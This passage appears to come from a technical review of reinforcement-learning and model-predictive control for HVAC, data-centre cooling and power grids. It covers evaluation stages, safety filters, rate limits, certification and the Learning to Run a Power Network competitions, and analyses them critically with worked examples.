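The largest savings come from comparing October and November with two days in May, so the difference in season may have contributed to them. One room provided a better comparison in summer, when the policy ran four units for 14 days and the old controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load.

The air supplied to the servers never exceeded its 25 °C limit during the trials. This is good evidence against frequent overheating, but weaker evidence against rare failures. A controller that exceeded the limit once a month on average would have about a 6 percent chance of running for 2,000 hours without exceeding it.

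Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a separate test rig of 22 servers, where a mistake would not affect customers. Two rival learning methods used less energy and would have ranked higher on that measure alone, but they let the air get too warm.

### Short experiments

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google showed that a few hours of deliberate experiments could be more useful than a week of ordinary records. They worked with dozens of air-handling units on one server floor. Every 30 seconds, their software changed each fan speed and valve position by a small random amount, keeping each within a safe range. After three hours, they had enough data to fit a simple linear model of the floor, which a model-predictive controller used to choose the settings.

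They fitted a second model to a week of records from the existing controllers, which was 56 times as much data. They fitted a third to three hours of data in which the controller always took the action it currently estimated to be best. They then used each model to control the floor for about a day.

| Training data | Average cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110.2 |
| A week of ordinary records | 117.9 |
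| Three hours without random changes | 140.4 |

The ordinary records were less useful because the old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning how the valve affected it. Random changes broke that pattern, so the model could learn the valve's effect.

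The MPC controller cost about 6 percent less than the existing controllers when it followed the same temperature rule, and about 9 percent less when it controlled the air near the servers directly. Lazic and colleagues describe these savings as potential because the tests were short. The existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cold and the servers were lightly loaded.

To make the costs comparable, the average included only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. This is reasonable, but it can help a bad controller, because the periods when it misses its targets are left out. Anyone using this method should report the discarded periods next to the cost.

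Three hours was long enough because air on a server floor responds within minutes. In a house with a time constant of nine hours, a three-hour experiment would show only 28 percent of the response to a lasting change. In a wastewater treatment plant, it would not show the slow effects on the microbes.

### A simulator that learned the old controller's habits

Ali and colleagues had neither a physics simulator nor permission to experiment when they started on the hotel valve controller from earlier sections, so they built a simulator from the hotel's logs. It predicted the effect of a valve position by finding the seven most similar moments in that unit's history and assuming that the changes that followed them would happen again.

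A made-up example shows the flaw. Suppose the old controller held the valve 20 percent open when a room was at 23 °C, and 80 percent open when it was at 26 °C. During training, the new policy tries opening the valve to 80 percent at 23 °C, a combination that isn't in the log. If the closest matches are moments at 23 °C, the valve was 20 percent open in all of them, so opening it further appears to do nothing. If the closest matches are moments with the valve 80 percent open, the room was hot in all of them, so an open valve appears to go with a hot room.

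Ali and colleagues found both errors. On most units, the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature, and on some the simulator had learned to associate open valves with hot rooms. In one training run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the simulator did not respond to the policy's actions.

The energy predictions were worse. At a second hotel, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened on 26 of 45 units, although it rose in the raw data. A policy trained on those units could earn energy rewards by opening valves. Forcing predicted energy use to rise with the valve position cut the error over six hours to about a sixth of its previous value. Cause-and-effect tests like those in the chiller trials would catch this fault before training begins.

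In simulation, the time one unit at the first hotel spent outside the comfort range had fallen from 57 to 42 percent, with about 10 percent less energy used. Ali and colleagues treat this as a result about the simulator, not the hotel.

### Learning from what actually happened

They eventually dropped the simulator. Policies trained from scratch in it ended up in situations that the logs did not cover, and every fix that worked moved the policies back towards the recorded data, where a simulator was unnecessary.

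The replacement learns from recorded transitions. Every five minutes, the software stores the state of the unit, the command that the valve received, the reward and the next state. At 2:00 each night, a small computer in the hotel uses these records to update the policy up to 10,000 times. A penalty discourages large departures from the policy already in service:

penalty = β × (difference in valve position / 10 percentage points)²

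The penalty for a 20-percentage-point departure from the existing controller is four times that for a 10-point one. The software also compares the estimated returns with those that followed in the records. In a 60-day replay without these safeguards, the policy drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller. The software scores each new version of the policy on Sundays held out of the training data and can restore the previous version if necessary.

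Recorded transitions show what actually followed each command, so they cannot reverse the effect of a valve as the simulator did. But they cover only the commands that somebody tried. While the AI runs in shadow mode, the old controller issues all the commands, so every night adds more examples of its usual behaviour. Lazic and colleagues found that a week of such data was less useful than three hours of data from random changes. The hotel will get data on new behaviour only when the AI controls some valves or someone approves a small experiment.

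### The order of evidence

Ali and colleagues rank five kinds of evidence, from a simulator score to certified savings. Each supports a different claim, so a very good result at one stage does not make up for skipping the next.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | How the policy handles simulated conditions, including rare ones | Whether the real plant responds in the same way |
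| Checks on held-out records | How far the policy departs from past control, and whether its estimated returns match recorded ones | What untried commands would do |
| Shadow mode | Whether the software copes with live data and proposes sensible commands | What any of those commands would do to the plant |
| Limited live trial | How the plant and its users respond on the units and in the weather tested | Effects in other seasons, on other units or beyond the trial's length |
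| Certified savings | How much less energy the building used than a stated baseline predicts | Which part of the system saved it, and any harm that the meter does not register |

A policy can score well on held-out records by imitating the old controller. One of the hotel's checks measures how far the new valve positions are from the old ones, so a perfect copy of the old controller would get the best possible score. Another counts how often the larger differences from the old positions are in a physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve when the room is too warm. It doesn't test whether the change is too large, so a policy that opens the valve fully for a room half a degree too warm gets full credit.

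Shadow mode does not test how a policy responds to the results of its own decisions. Suppose the policy always proposes a valve position 10 points lower than the old controller's. The log would show a comfortable room and a modest difference between the two positions. With the policy in control, the room would warm up, and the policy would have to respond to temperatures that did not occur in the shadow trial.

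Limited live trials are the first stage that can show whether the controller works. They should start where a mistake is easy to reverse. In the Chinese data centre, for example, the old controllers kept running most of the cooling units at first. The hotel team plans to alternate days between the AI and the old controller. A later section covers how long a trial must last and how to calculate the savings.

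### The 104-unit shadow trial

The hotel's shadow trial began on 19 September 2026. It uses a frozen version of the older, simulator-trained policy, so it provides no direct evidence about the version that learns every night.

The software worked well in the trial. A round trip for 95 units took less than 0.2 seconds, with five minutes available, and none of the AI's commands reached a valve. The policy generally proposed opening the valves further in warmer rooms (correlation 0.55), so it had not learned the reversed relationship that appeared in parts of the simulator.

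The policy did less well on a type of fan-coil unit it had never trained on, and its commands there tended to jump between the extremes. In the live data, the fan was also off in 23 percent of the fan-coil readings, but the training data had no fan status and treated every fan as running. Opening the valve does little to cool the room when the fan is off, so the policy had learned from examples that attributed the fan's effects to the valve.

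The trial could not show whether the AI would save energy, because the old controller was still running the valves. The energy meter was out of order, but even a working meter would have measured only the old controller's energy use. The AI's effects on comfort, wear and guests' complaints are also unknown.

Despite these gaps, the hotel software's rule for leaving shadow mode is lenient. A unit can qualify after five hours if the predicted rate of comfort violations is below 40 percent, although a separate setting must also permit live commands. Five hours may not include both a hot afternoon and a cool night. The predicted rate also comes from the system under test, so a faulty prediction could let a unit qualify when it shouldn't.

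### Release criteria and reasons to stop

The team should write down what counts as a pass before the test starts, because afterwards it can find many ways to call the result a success. A useless controller with a 5 percent chance of passing each of five independent measures has a 23 percent chance of passing at least one.

Ali and colleagues set criteria in advance for the first four weeks of nightly learning:

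- The typical difference from the policy in service is at most 5 percentage points of valve position.
- Fewer than 10 percent of commands are at the extremes.
- The error in the estimated returns is falling.
- The share of large departures that point in a sensible direction is no lower than in the first week.
- The software logs no errors.

These criteria would detect a new policy that was out of control, but they would not show that it was better than the current one, because none of them measures comfort or energy use. Staying close to the current policy is also less reassuring for the fan-coil units, where that policy jumps between extremes.

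A live trial needs pass criteria based on outcomes. For example, the team might extend the AI from ten rooms to thirty only if, over 14 days of alternating daily between the AI and the old controller, those ten rooms spend no more hours above 25 °C under the AI than under the old controller. The team should also decide in advance how to treat missing data. Otherwise, if a meter breaks, people who are keen to go ahead will have to decide whether the trial still counts as a pass.

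The approval should apply to one identified version of the software. A controller that learns every night changes slightly each time, so either every new version has to pass automated checks or the team has to freeze one version for the trial. Ali and colleagues score the exact file that will go into service, which avoids testing one version and releasing another.

Some findings should stop a release even if the overall score is good:

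- A policy that ignores the sensors scores as well as the candidate. The test is too easy, and the team needs harder weather or a busier building.
- Opening a valve lowers the predicted energy use, or changes nothing, on any unit that the AI will control.
- Most of the predicted saving comes from actions that are rare or absent in the records. The team should try those actions in a small experiment first.
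- Live readings differ from the training data in a way that changes what an action does, as with the hotel's fans.
- The meter or sensor that defines the main criterion is missing, or the controller's own prediction has replaced it.
- The plant responds more slowly than the trial lasts, and nobody is measuring an earlier sign of harm.

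## Limiting and overriding the controller's actions

Even a controller that passed every test will meet conditions the tests left out. Most plants therefore put a safety layer between the controller and the equipment. This layer is fixed logic that can block, alter or replace a command. Timing is the hard part in a slow plant, because a limit that prevents sudden mistakes also slows the response to a real emergency.

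### Google's data centres from 2016 to 2018

Google's AI for data-centre cooling at first made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted the PUE that different settings would produce. Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could check each recommendation against the operating limits. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, report that the system cut cooling energy by 40 percent and the overhead part of PUE by 15 percent. Their published evidence is a graph of one test day, on which PUE fell when the recommendations were turned on and rose again when they were turned off. This suggests that the recommendations lowered PUE immediately, but a single day can't establish an average saving.

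Carrying out the recommendations by hand took the operators too much effort, and they asked for automatic control. By August 2018, the AI was setting the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use within its limits, and sent them to the site. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms:

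| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the AI has low confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each command in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the plant |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation |
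| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant whenever the AI is off |
| Human override | Lets operators overrule the AI at any time |

The cloud software checks commands against limits that operators wrote, and the local control system checks them against a separate list of its own. The local check can therefore stop a bad command caused by a fault in the cloud software or a garbled message. It does not protect against a fault that affects both checks, such as a temperature sensor that reads too low.

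Gamble and Gao report a 12 percent saving in electricity per ton of cooling at launch, rising to about 30 percent over nine months. They attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. Because they compare against historical performance, weather and changes to the equipment could also have contributed. Electricity per ton of cooling is a ratio, like PUE, so it can improve while total electricity use rises.

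Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how they had done it, but it seems never to have appeared. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and Deepmind Take 2 AI to Control Googles Data Center Cooling* (2018) noted that much of the data was still unpublished. The later technical papers by Lazic and colleagues and Luo and colleagues cover other systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre system as confirmed RL because it lacks a public primary source. Google's two posts also omit the limits, the method for calculating the baseline and how often each safety mechanism intervened. The last omission matters most here because it leaves nobody outside the company able to tell which of the eight mechanisms had any effect.

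### Range limits, rate limits and minimum run times

The simplest safety layer restricts each command to a fixed range. Google kept its AI within a narrower range than the plant could handle, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it later. On the server floor, Lazic and colleagues took the safe range for each fan and valve from past records. For a site without records, they suggest starting with a narrow range and expanding it gradually.

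A permitted command can still lead to an unacceptable result. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran an MPC and an RL controller for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Neither could set the thermostat below 17 °C. Both saved roughly a fifth of the heat pump's energy, but the RL controller kept the house cooler and led to three reports of discomfort. The 17 °C limit prevented the house from getting dangerously cold but did not ensure comfort.

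A rate limit restricts how far a command can move in one step. In the hotel software of Ali and colleagues, it works like this:

new valve position = last position + (proposed position − last position, cut to between −10 and +10 points)

Each command can move the valve at most 10 percentage points from the last position it received, whether that came from the AI or the old controller, so neither an extreme proposal nor a change of controller can make the valve jump. But a closed valve needs ten five-minute steps, or 50 minutes, to open fully. If flow is proportional to opening, the room receives less than half as much chilled water in that time as it would if the valve opened at once.

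*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports the effects of rate limits in a model of the cooling for the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee. To avoid pressure surges and thermal shock, the limits allowed the water flow to change by at most 50 kilograms per second, and the supply temperature by at most 1 °C, in any ten minutes. They reduced the energy saving from 30.1 to 27.8 percent. They also raised the number of ten-minute records above the 42 °C planning limit from zero to nine, out of 47,186. None reached the equipment limit of 45 °C.

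Those nine occurred even though the model had an emergency rule that lifted the limit on flow when the water got too hot. The pumps were already at full capacity each time. The rule did not lift the limit on supply temperature, which is probably why the version without rate limits avoided the problem.

One remedy is to make the limit one-sided, so that a cooling valve can open quickly but only close slowly. A faulty sensor could then cause a sudden opening, which wastes energy but is less harmful than overheating. Another remedy is to include the limit in the planning problem. Lazic and colleagues did this with rate limits in MPC, so the controller could account for how slowly its valves would move and start earlier. If the limit is applied after the decision, the controller can't account for it unless it was also trained with the limit in place.

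Minimum run times serve the same purpose as the two-hour switching limit in the chiller trials. The software records when a machine last started and does not stop it until the required time has passed, whatever the algorithm has learned. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) instead tried penalizing compressor wear in a heat pump controller's reward. In simulation, soft actor-critic learned to vary the heat pump's output smoothly, but proximal policy optimization switched it on and off more often than the baseline controller did.

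Several limits together can be much stricter than any one alone. The hotel software also has a guard that holds a valve position for three steps and ignores changes smaller than 2 points. If the hold applied after every 10-point move, opening the valve fully would take two and a half hours. Engineers should time a full emergency movement with all the limits active before the AI goes live.

### Choosing the nearest allowed action

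Some limits apply to a combination of settings, so adjusting each command separately doesn't work. A projection finds the allowed combination closest to the controller's commands. If two pumps must together deliver at least 100 litres a second and the commands are 40 and 30, the nearest allowed pair is 55 and 45, which adds half of the missing 30 litres to each pump.

The nearest pair may not use the least power. If the first pump is more efficient, 70 and 30 would use less. Which action is nearest also depends on how the variables are scaled, since a 1 °C change in a setpoint can't be compared directly with a change of one litre a second in a flow. An earlier section described a projected policy whose energy use worsened late in training, which is a reason to monitor how a learning controller responds to these corrections.

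An on/off command can't be adjusted to the nearest allowed value, so the software masks forbidden choices, removing them before the controller chooses. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) describes an industrial microgrid where the software masks discrete actions that would break the process rules and reduces storage commands to what the store can physically deliver. For instance, a battery with 50 kilowatt-hours left can supply at most 200 kilowatts for the next 15 minutes, even if its rated power is higher.

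### Acting before the limit

A room that has reached its temperature limit will often keep warming past it, even after an immediate intervention. When to intervene therefore depends on how fast the temperature is rising and how long the equipment takes to stop the rise.

Suppose a room warms by 2.4 °C an hour with its cooling valve closed, and a fully open valve removes enough heat to lower the temperature by 4 °C an hour if nothing else warmed it. The valve has to be 60 percent open to stop the rise, which takes 30 minutes at 10 points per five-minute step. Suppose too that each change in the valve takes 10 minutes to affect the room. For those first 10 minutes, the room warms at the full rate. Over the next 30 minutes, the rate falls steadily to zero, so it averages half. The further rise is

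r × (d + t/2) = 2.4 °C per hour × (10 + 15) / 60 hours = 1.0 °C,

where r is the present rate of warming, d is the delay and t is the time the valve needs to stop the rise. The safety layer should therefore start opening the valve as soon as

limit − temperature ≤ r × (d + t/2) + an allowance for error.

With a limit of 26 °C and no allowance for error, the trigger is 25 °C. The table treats the valve's ten steps as one smooth movement.

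| Response | Peak temperature | Time above 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 26 °C with the rate limit | 27.0 °C | 88 minutes |
| Start at 26 °C without the rate limit | 26.4 °C | 25 minutes |
| Start at 25 °C with the rate limit | 26.0 °C | None |

A fixed alarm temperature cannot replace this calculation, because the margin needed grows faster than the rate of warming. If the room warms at 3.6 °C an hour, the valve has to open to 90 percent, which takes 45 minutes, and the temperature rises a further 1.95 °C. Warming that is 50 percent faster needs almost twice the margin. If the room warms by more than 4 °C an hour, this valve cannot stop it, and the only protection is to cool the room beforehand or bring in other equipment.

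The rate is also hard to measure accurately. If two readings five minutes apart are each wrong by up to 0.1 °C, the calculated rate can be off by 2.4 °C an hour, as much as the true rate in the example. Over 30 minutes, the same errors change the rate by at most 0.4 °C an hour. A rate calculated over the longer period is slower to reflect a sudden change, so the allowance for error has to cover that delay.

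The same formula applies to stored water. Suppose inflow to a reservoir exceeds outflow by 20 cubic metres a second, and rules protecting people downstream allow the outflow to rise by only 5 cubic metres a second each hour. Matching the inflow takes four hours, during which the reservoir gains 144,000 cubic metres. If its surface covers half a square kilometre, the level rises by 29 centimetres after the operator starts to respond.

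In a wastewater works, a safety layer triggered by high ammonia may step in too late. The microbes in the earlier example lost a fifth of their number in a week of low oxygen, possibly without affecting the ammonia readings. If full aeration then lets them grow 3 percent a day faster than the plant removes them, replacing the loss takes another week. By the time ammonia was high, days of poor treatment would already be unavoidable, so the safety layer would do better to limit how long the oxygen can stay low.

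### Checking that a recovery still exists

A more general safety layer simulates the recovery instead of using a formula. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes one version, which needs a backup policy, meaning a simple rule that can bring the plant back to safety. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the plant's state after the proposed action.
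2. It simulates the backup policy from that state for a fixed period.
3. It accepts the proposal if the simulated plant reaches a state that is known to be safe, without breaking a limit on the way.
4. Otherwise, it applies the backup policy's action.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) calls the states that pass such a test the recoverable set. Suppose the warming room is at 24.9 °C and the controller proposes keeping the valve closed for five more minutes. A filter that checks only the next step predicts 25.1 °C and accepts the proposal, but one that simulates the recovery rejects it because the room would peak at 26.1 °C even if the valve started opening straight afterwards. One-step checks suit limits on quantities that respond within a step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026),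 for example, rejects a switching action if a one-step simulation shows any line above its rating.

A predictive safety filter makes a smaller correction than switching to the backup policy. It searches for the action that is closest to the controller's proposal and still allows a safe recovery, so it might open the valve by only 5 points. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) states that the safety guarantee requires a correct prediction and a recovery that ends in a set of states the plant can stay in indefinitely. If an open window doubles the warming rate and the prediction doesn't account for it, the filter may approve an action that makes a safe recovery impossible.

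*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a shared weakness in these designs, which judge the controller's proposal by what would happen if the backup took over immediately afterwards. Suppose the backup policy for a building runs only one chiller, while the AI plans to start a second in half an hour. The filter may reject this safe plan because one chiller could not provide enough cooling. A weak backup policy therefore wastes energy even when nothing goes wrong. Looking further ahead can help. In a simulation in *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), a filter that looked 40 steps ahead let two rooms get closer to their 20 °C target than a filter with no prediction did.

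In building control, the benefit of filtering a controller's actions has so far appeared mainly in simulation. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) gave an RL controller a reward that prioritized requests to adjust electricity demand over comfort, but the controller still missed some requests. With a filter, it met them all with very little loss of performance. The filtered controller cost 64.5 percent less to run than a set of fixed rules, but those rules ignored electricity prices, which makes them easy to beat.

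The recent hardware tests are on vehicles. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race a real car around an oval track while a filter corrected the steering and speed. The filter slowed the car before the bends, added up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to the driver's steering request and kept the car on the track. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) put a filter around an RL policy that had learned without regard to safety, and tested the combination on a real loader in construction-site conditions.

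These tests show that filters can work with real sensors and imperfect models. They are weaker evidence for slow plants, where the prediction has to hold for hours. The car's filter calculated a correction in about 3 milliseconds, and the result could be measured almost at once. A filter for a building has plenty of computing time, but an error in its model might not show up for an hour.

### Returning control to the existing rules

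When no allowed action exists or the controller keeps performing badly, something else has to run the plant. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives robots an ordered list of fallbacks: stop, back up to an earlier safe position, plan again, and call a person. A cooling plant can't simply stop, because the building keeps warming up when the chillers are off. It normally falls back on its existing control rules, as in the chiller trials.

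Software needs a threshold for switching back to the old controller. The hotel system automatically switches a unit back when its measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60 percent. That would catch a controller that had failed completely, but a room could be uncomfortable more than half the time without triggering the switch. A threshold based on the old controller's violation rate would be stricter and easier to defend.

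The existing rules take over the plant in whatever condition the AI left it. If the AI has let a building warm to just below its limit, the rules start from a state they may never have recovered from before. Their control loops may also have accumulated a large integral term while the AI was in charge, which would produce the kind of overshoot described in the previous section. Google's smooth transfer addresses part of this. A team can test the rest by deliberately handing control back on a mild day, from the most extreme state the AI is allowed to reach. If the rules can't recover from that state, the AI's limits are too wide.

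### Certifying a trained policy in advance

Certification is an attempt to prove, before releasing a policy, that it will keep the plant within its limits, so that no filter has to check each action. In August 2026, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues attempted this in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* for a policy that sets heating and cooling temperatures in eight zones of a simulated residential site in Morocco. The zones had to stay between 20 and 26 °C.

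The argument starts from a simulated year of ten-minute steps. For each recorded state, the simulator shows the temperatures one step later. Ziadi and colleagues then calculated how different those temperatures could be if the plant started from a slightly different state. They used Lipschitz constants, each of which is the most that an output can change per unit of change in an input. Multiplying each constant by the gap between recorded states and adding up the results gave

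0.372 (zone temperatures) + 0.277 (weather and other readings) + 0.332 (the policy's response) + 0.016 (disturbances) = 0.997 °C.

If every recorded temperature is at least 0.997 °C inside the limits, then any state close enough to a recorded one also leads to a temperature inside the limits. This 0.997 °C buffer must be smaller than 3 °C, half the width of the comfort range, or no temperature could satisfy the condition. The published safety margin is the difference between these two numbers, 3 − 0.997 = 2.003 °C. It does not measure how far the rooms are from their limits, since a room at 21 °C, only 1 °C from the limit, would pass.

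The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- **The constants are large enough.** Ziadi and colleagues could calculate a firm bound for the policy's neural network, but they estimated the building's constants from the largest changes in the simulated data. A larger change could occur in conditions that the data do not include.
- **The records cover every relevant state.** The study measured coverage by the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour. This can be tiny even when there are large gaps. If half the records were packed around 21 °C and half around 25 °C, every record would have a close neighbour, but none would be near 23 °C.
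- **Every recorded temperature is far enough inside the limits.** The theorem requires temperatures between 20.997 and 25.003 °C. The study supports this condition with a plot and the statement that all zones stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is not sufficient.
- **The simulator matches the building.** The simulated occupants followed a fixed daily timetable, and the equipment had idealised performance.

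The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The constant for zone temperatures is 34.6 and the gap between records is 0.0107 °C. If the gap were 0.1 °C, their product alone would be 3.46 °C and the certificate would fail.

The certified policy also differs from those in the study's energy comparison. Ziadi and colleagues retrained it with 99 percent of the reward's weight on comfort, because policies that put more weight on energy ran closer to the comfort limits. The original version broke those limits in 15.4 percent of steps and used 2.4 percent less energy than the rule-based controller. The 27.6 percent energy saving in the abstract came from a third policy, which broke the limits in 37.8 percent of steps. The study does not report the certified policy's energy use, so it provides no evidence that one policy can be certified and also save that much energy.

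A certificate also covers only the version that someone analysed, so the hotel's nightly learner would need a new one each morning.

### What the override rate reveals

A good safety layer can hide a bad objective. Suppose a reward counts only energy, so the controller always proposes a closed cooling valve, and a filter opens the valve just in time to keep the room below 26 °C. The records show low energy use and no violations, even though the filter makes every decision to cool. The temperature stays near its limit all day, so the occupants get the worst conditions allowed, and any error in the filter's model can cause a violation.

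Training a controller without its filter makes this more likely. *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned filters for robots, found that a policy that did not train through the filter performed its task worse and was slightly less safe. That policy probably proposed more unsafe actions, leaving the filter with more to correct. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each policy with the filter it will have in use, so the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Neither approach fixes a reward that leaves out comfort, because a policy can learn to stay just inside the filter's boundary and still ignore everything the boundary does not cover.

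To detect the problem, the software has to store the command the controller proposed, the command the equipment received and the rule that changed it. The simplest measure is the share of commands that the safety layer altered. The robot study with the ordered fallbacks recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback alongside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

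An average override rate can hide overrides that are concentrated in particular hours or units. With five-minute steps, a rate of 2 percent is about six commands a day. If all six fall between 14:00 and 16:00, the safety layer is changing a quarter of the commands during the hottest part of the day. In the hotel's shadow trial, Ali and colleagues found that the rate limit rarely applied, since the average movement was 5.6 points and the limit was 10. But the limit would matter far more for the fan-coil units whose proposed commands jumped between the extremes. Separate override rates for each unit, hour and rule would show these differences.

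The size of the correction also matters. Trimming a valve command from 62 to 60 percent fifty times a day may mean only that a limit is slightly tight, but raising it from 0 to 60 percent once a day means that the controller is closing the valve when, by the safety layer's rules, the room needs substantial flow. If corrections become more frequent over several weeks, the cause could be a drifting sensor, a dirty heat exchanger or a newly trained policy, and the date the increase began helps to identify which.

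An override rate of zero also needs checking, because it may mean that the safety layer is disconnected. During commissioning, an engineer can isolate the equipment, send a forbidden command and confirm that the layer blocks it. The test takes a few minutes and can be repeated after every software update.

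## Dividing decisions between operators and AI in grid control rooms

Fixed logic can overrule a bad command to a cooling valve, but in a transmission grid a person usually makes the last check. Control-room operators choose or approve the changes that keep power flowing, with anywhere from minutes to hours to prepare. If an AI takes over part of this work, its designers have to decide what it should minimise, which actions it may take alone and when it should call for help.

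### What grid operators have to do

Operators have to keep every line within its thermal limit, keep voltages in a safe range and match generation to demand (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). They also try to follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. Suppose three identical lines share 300 megawatts and each can carry 140. Each line is within its limit, but if one trips, the other two have to carry 150 each. This breaks the N−1 rule, so the operator has to cut the total to 280 megawatts before any line trips.

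Power divides among all the available routes, so operators can't send it down a line of their choice. They can pay some power stations to produce more and others less, which they call redispatch. They can also change the grid's topology (what is connected to what) at almost no cost, by switching a line or splitting a substation into two separate connection points.

Suppose a power station supplies a town with 150 megawatts over a direct line and over a detour of two lines through another substation. All three lines have the same impedance, so the detour has twice the impedance of the direct line and carries half as much power. The direct line carries 100 megawatts but is rated at 90, while the detour carries 50 megawatts over lines rated at 160. Replacement power from the substation on the detour costs an extra €40 per megawatt-hour.

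| Action | Load on direct line | Extra cost | If a line on the detour then trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 MW | None | The overload gets worse |
| Move 30 MW of generation to the detour | 90 MW | €1,200 an hour | The direct line overloads, leaving minutes to act |
| Disconnect the direct line | 0 MW | Almost none | The town loses power at once |

A controller that minimised cost while keeping the town supplied and every line within its limit would disconnect the line, and its score would show no problem until the next fault.

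### Why avoiding blackouts is hard to reward

The obvious objective, avoiding blackouts at the lowest cost, gives a learning algorithm very little feedback. A week has 2,016 five-minute steps, and a blackout happens in at most one of them. Before a blackout, a reward for survival is the same after good and bad actions, and the action that made the blackout likely may have come hours earlier.

Cost is available at every step but can mislead the algorithm. If a blackout on Tuesday ends the simulation, no cost accrues for the rest of the week, so the controller that fails first could have the lowest total. The objective therefore has to include a penalty for unserved demand. That penalty is large, rare and late, the combination described in an earlier section as the hardest to learn from.

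### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions on this problem in 2019. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, that controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, and the run ends when any customer loses supply. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition, which lasted six weeks and ended with tests on ten secret scenarios. Later competitions used larger grids.

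| Year | Simulated grid | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 substations, 20 lines | Learned values for each action, starting from imitation of an expert program |
| 2020 | 59 lines in one of two tracks | Neural network tuned by evolutionary search |
| 2021 | A third of a 118-substation grid | Learned predictions combined with simulation |
| 2022 | 118 substations, 186 lines | Tree search, which simulates sequences of actions |
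| 2023 | Repeat of 2022 | Reinforcement learning with hand-written rules |

The late-2020 competition had more than 70,000 possible topology actions. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, which made surviving a fault part of the task. The other used unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, explain the score for each simulated week:

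- −100 for an immediate blackout
- 0 for doing as well as an agent that takes no action
- 80 for completing the week
- 100 for completing it and cutting operating costs by a further 20 percent

A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with averages of 59.26 and 51.06 over 24 weeks. An agent could score 60 by completing 18 of the weeks and doing no better than the passive agent in the other six. No team earned any of the points for lower costs, so the scores reflect only how well the agents avoided blackouts.

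Baidu rewarded its agent for how long it survived. The team gained about ten points in the final days by switching to evolutionary search, which compares policies on complete runs, much like the search for release policies at Lake Como. In the track with unfamiliar energy mixes, a program that simulated 200 chosen actions and picked the best came second with a score of 49.32, so learning was not essential to a good score. Every agent in the top ten simulated its actions before taking them.

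Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used the 14-substation grid again to test which rewards work best with tree search. Each run could last up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Reward | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| Survival only | 7,937 |
| The reward from an earlier tree-search agent | 7,486 |
| Low energy losses in the lines | 6,705 |
| Several objectives combined | 4,484 |

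The simplest reward performed best, probably because tree search can detect that a simulated sequence of actions ends in a blackout before the agent takes the first step. The agent rewarded for low losses trained more slowly and did not finish in the time allowed, so its result may understate what it could do.

Surviving 98.43 percent of the steps is still far less reliable than a real grid needs. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one run in 32 would end in a blackout, or one every two and a half years of operation. The test is deliberately hard, since the grid lasts only about three days if nobody acts. But the figures average the best point in each of four training runs, so they overstate the agent's performance.

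A survival reward also doesn't measure spare capacity. A grid that would black out after any single fault earns the same reward as a secure one, so the reward reflects the N−1 rule only if faults occur often enough in the simulator. Scores from different years aren't comparable, because each competition used different data. *RL2Grid* (2025) standardises the tasks and adds a rule, written with grid operators, that imitates how people run a real grid.

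### Rewarding an agent for calling the operator

In the 2021 competition, agents also had to warn a simulated operator when they were about to fail. An agent could raise an alarm at any step and had to name one of three areas. To discourage constant alarms, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, gave the operator an attention budget. Each alarm used one unit. The budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to three, so an agent that had used it up had to wait 16 hours before raising another alarm.

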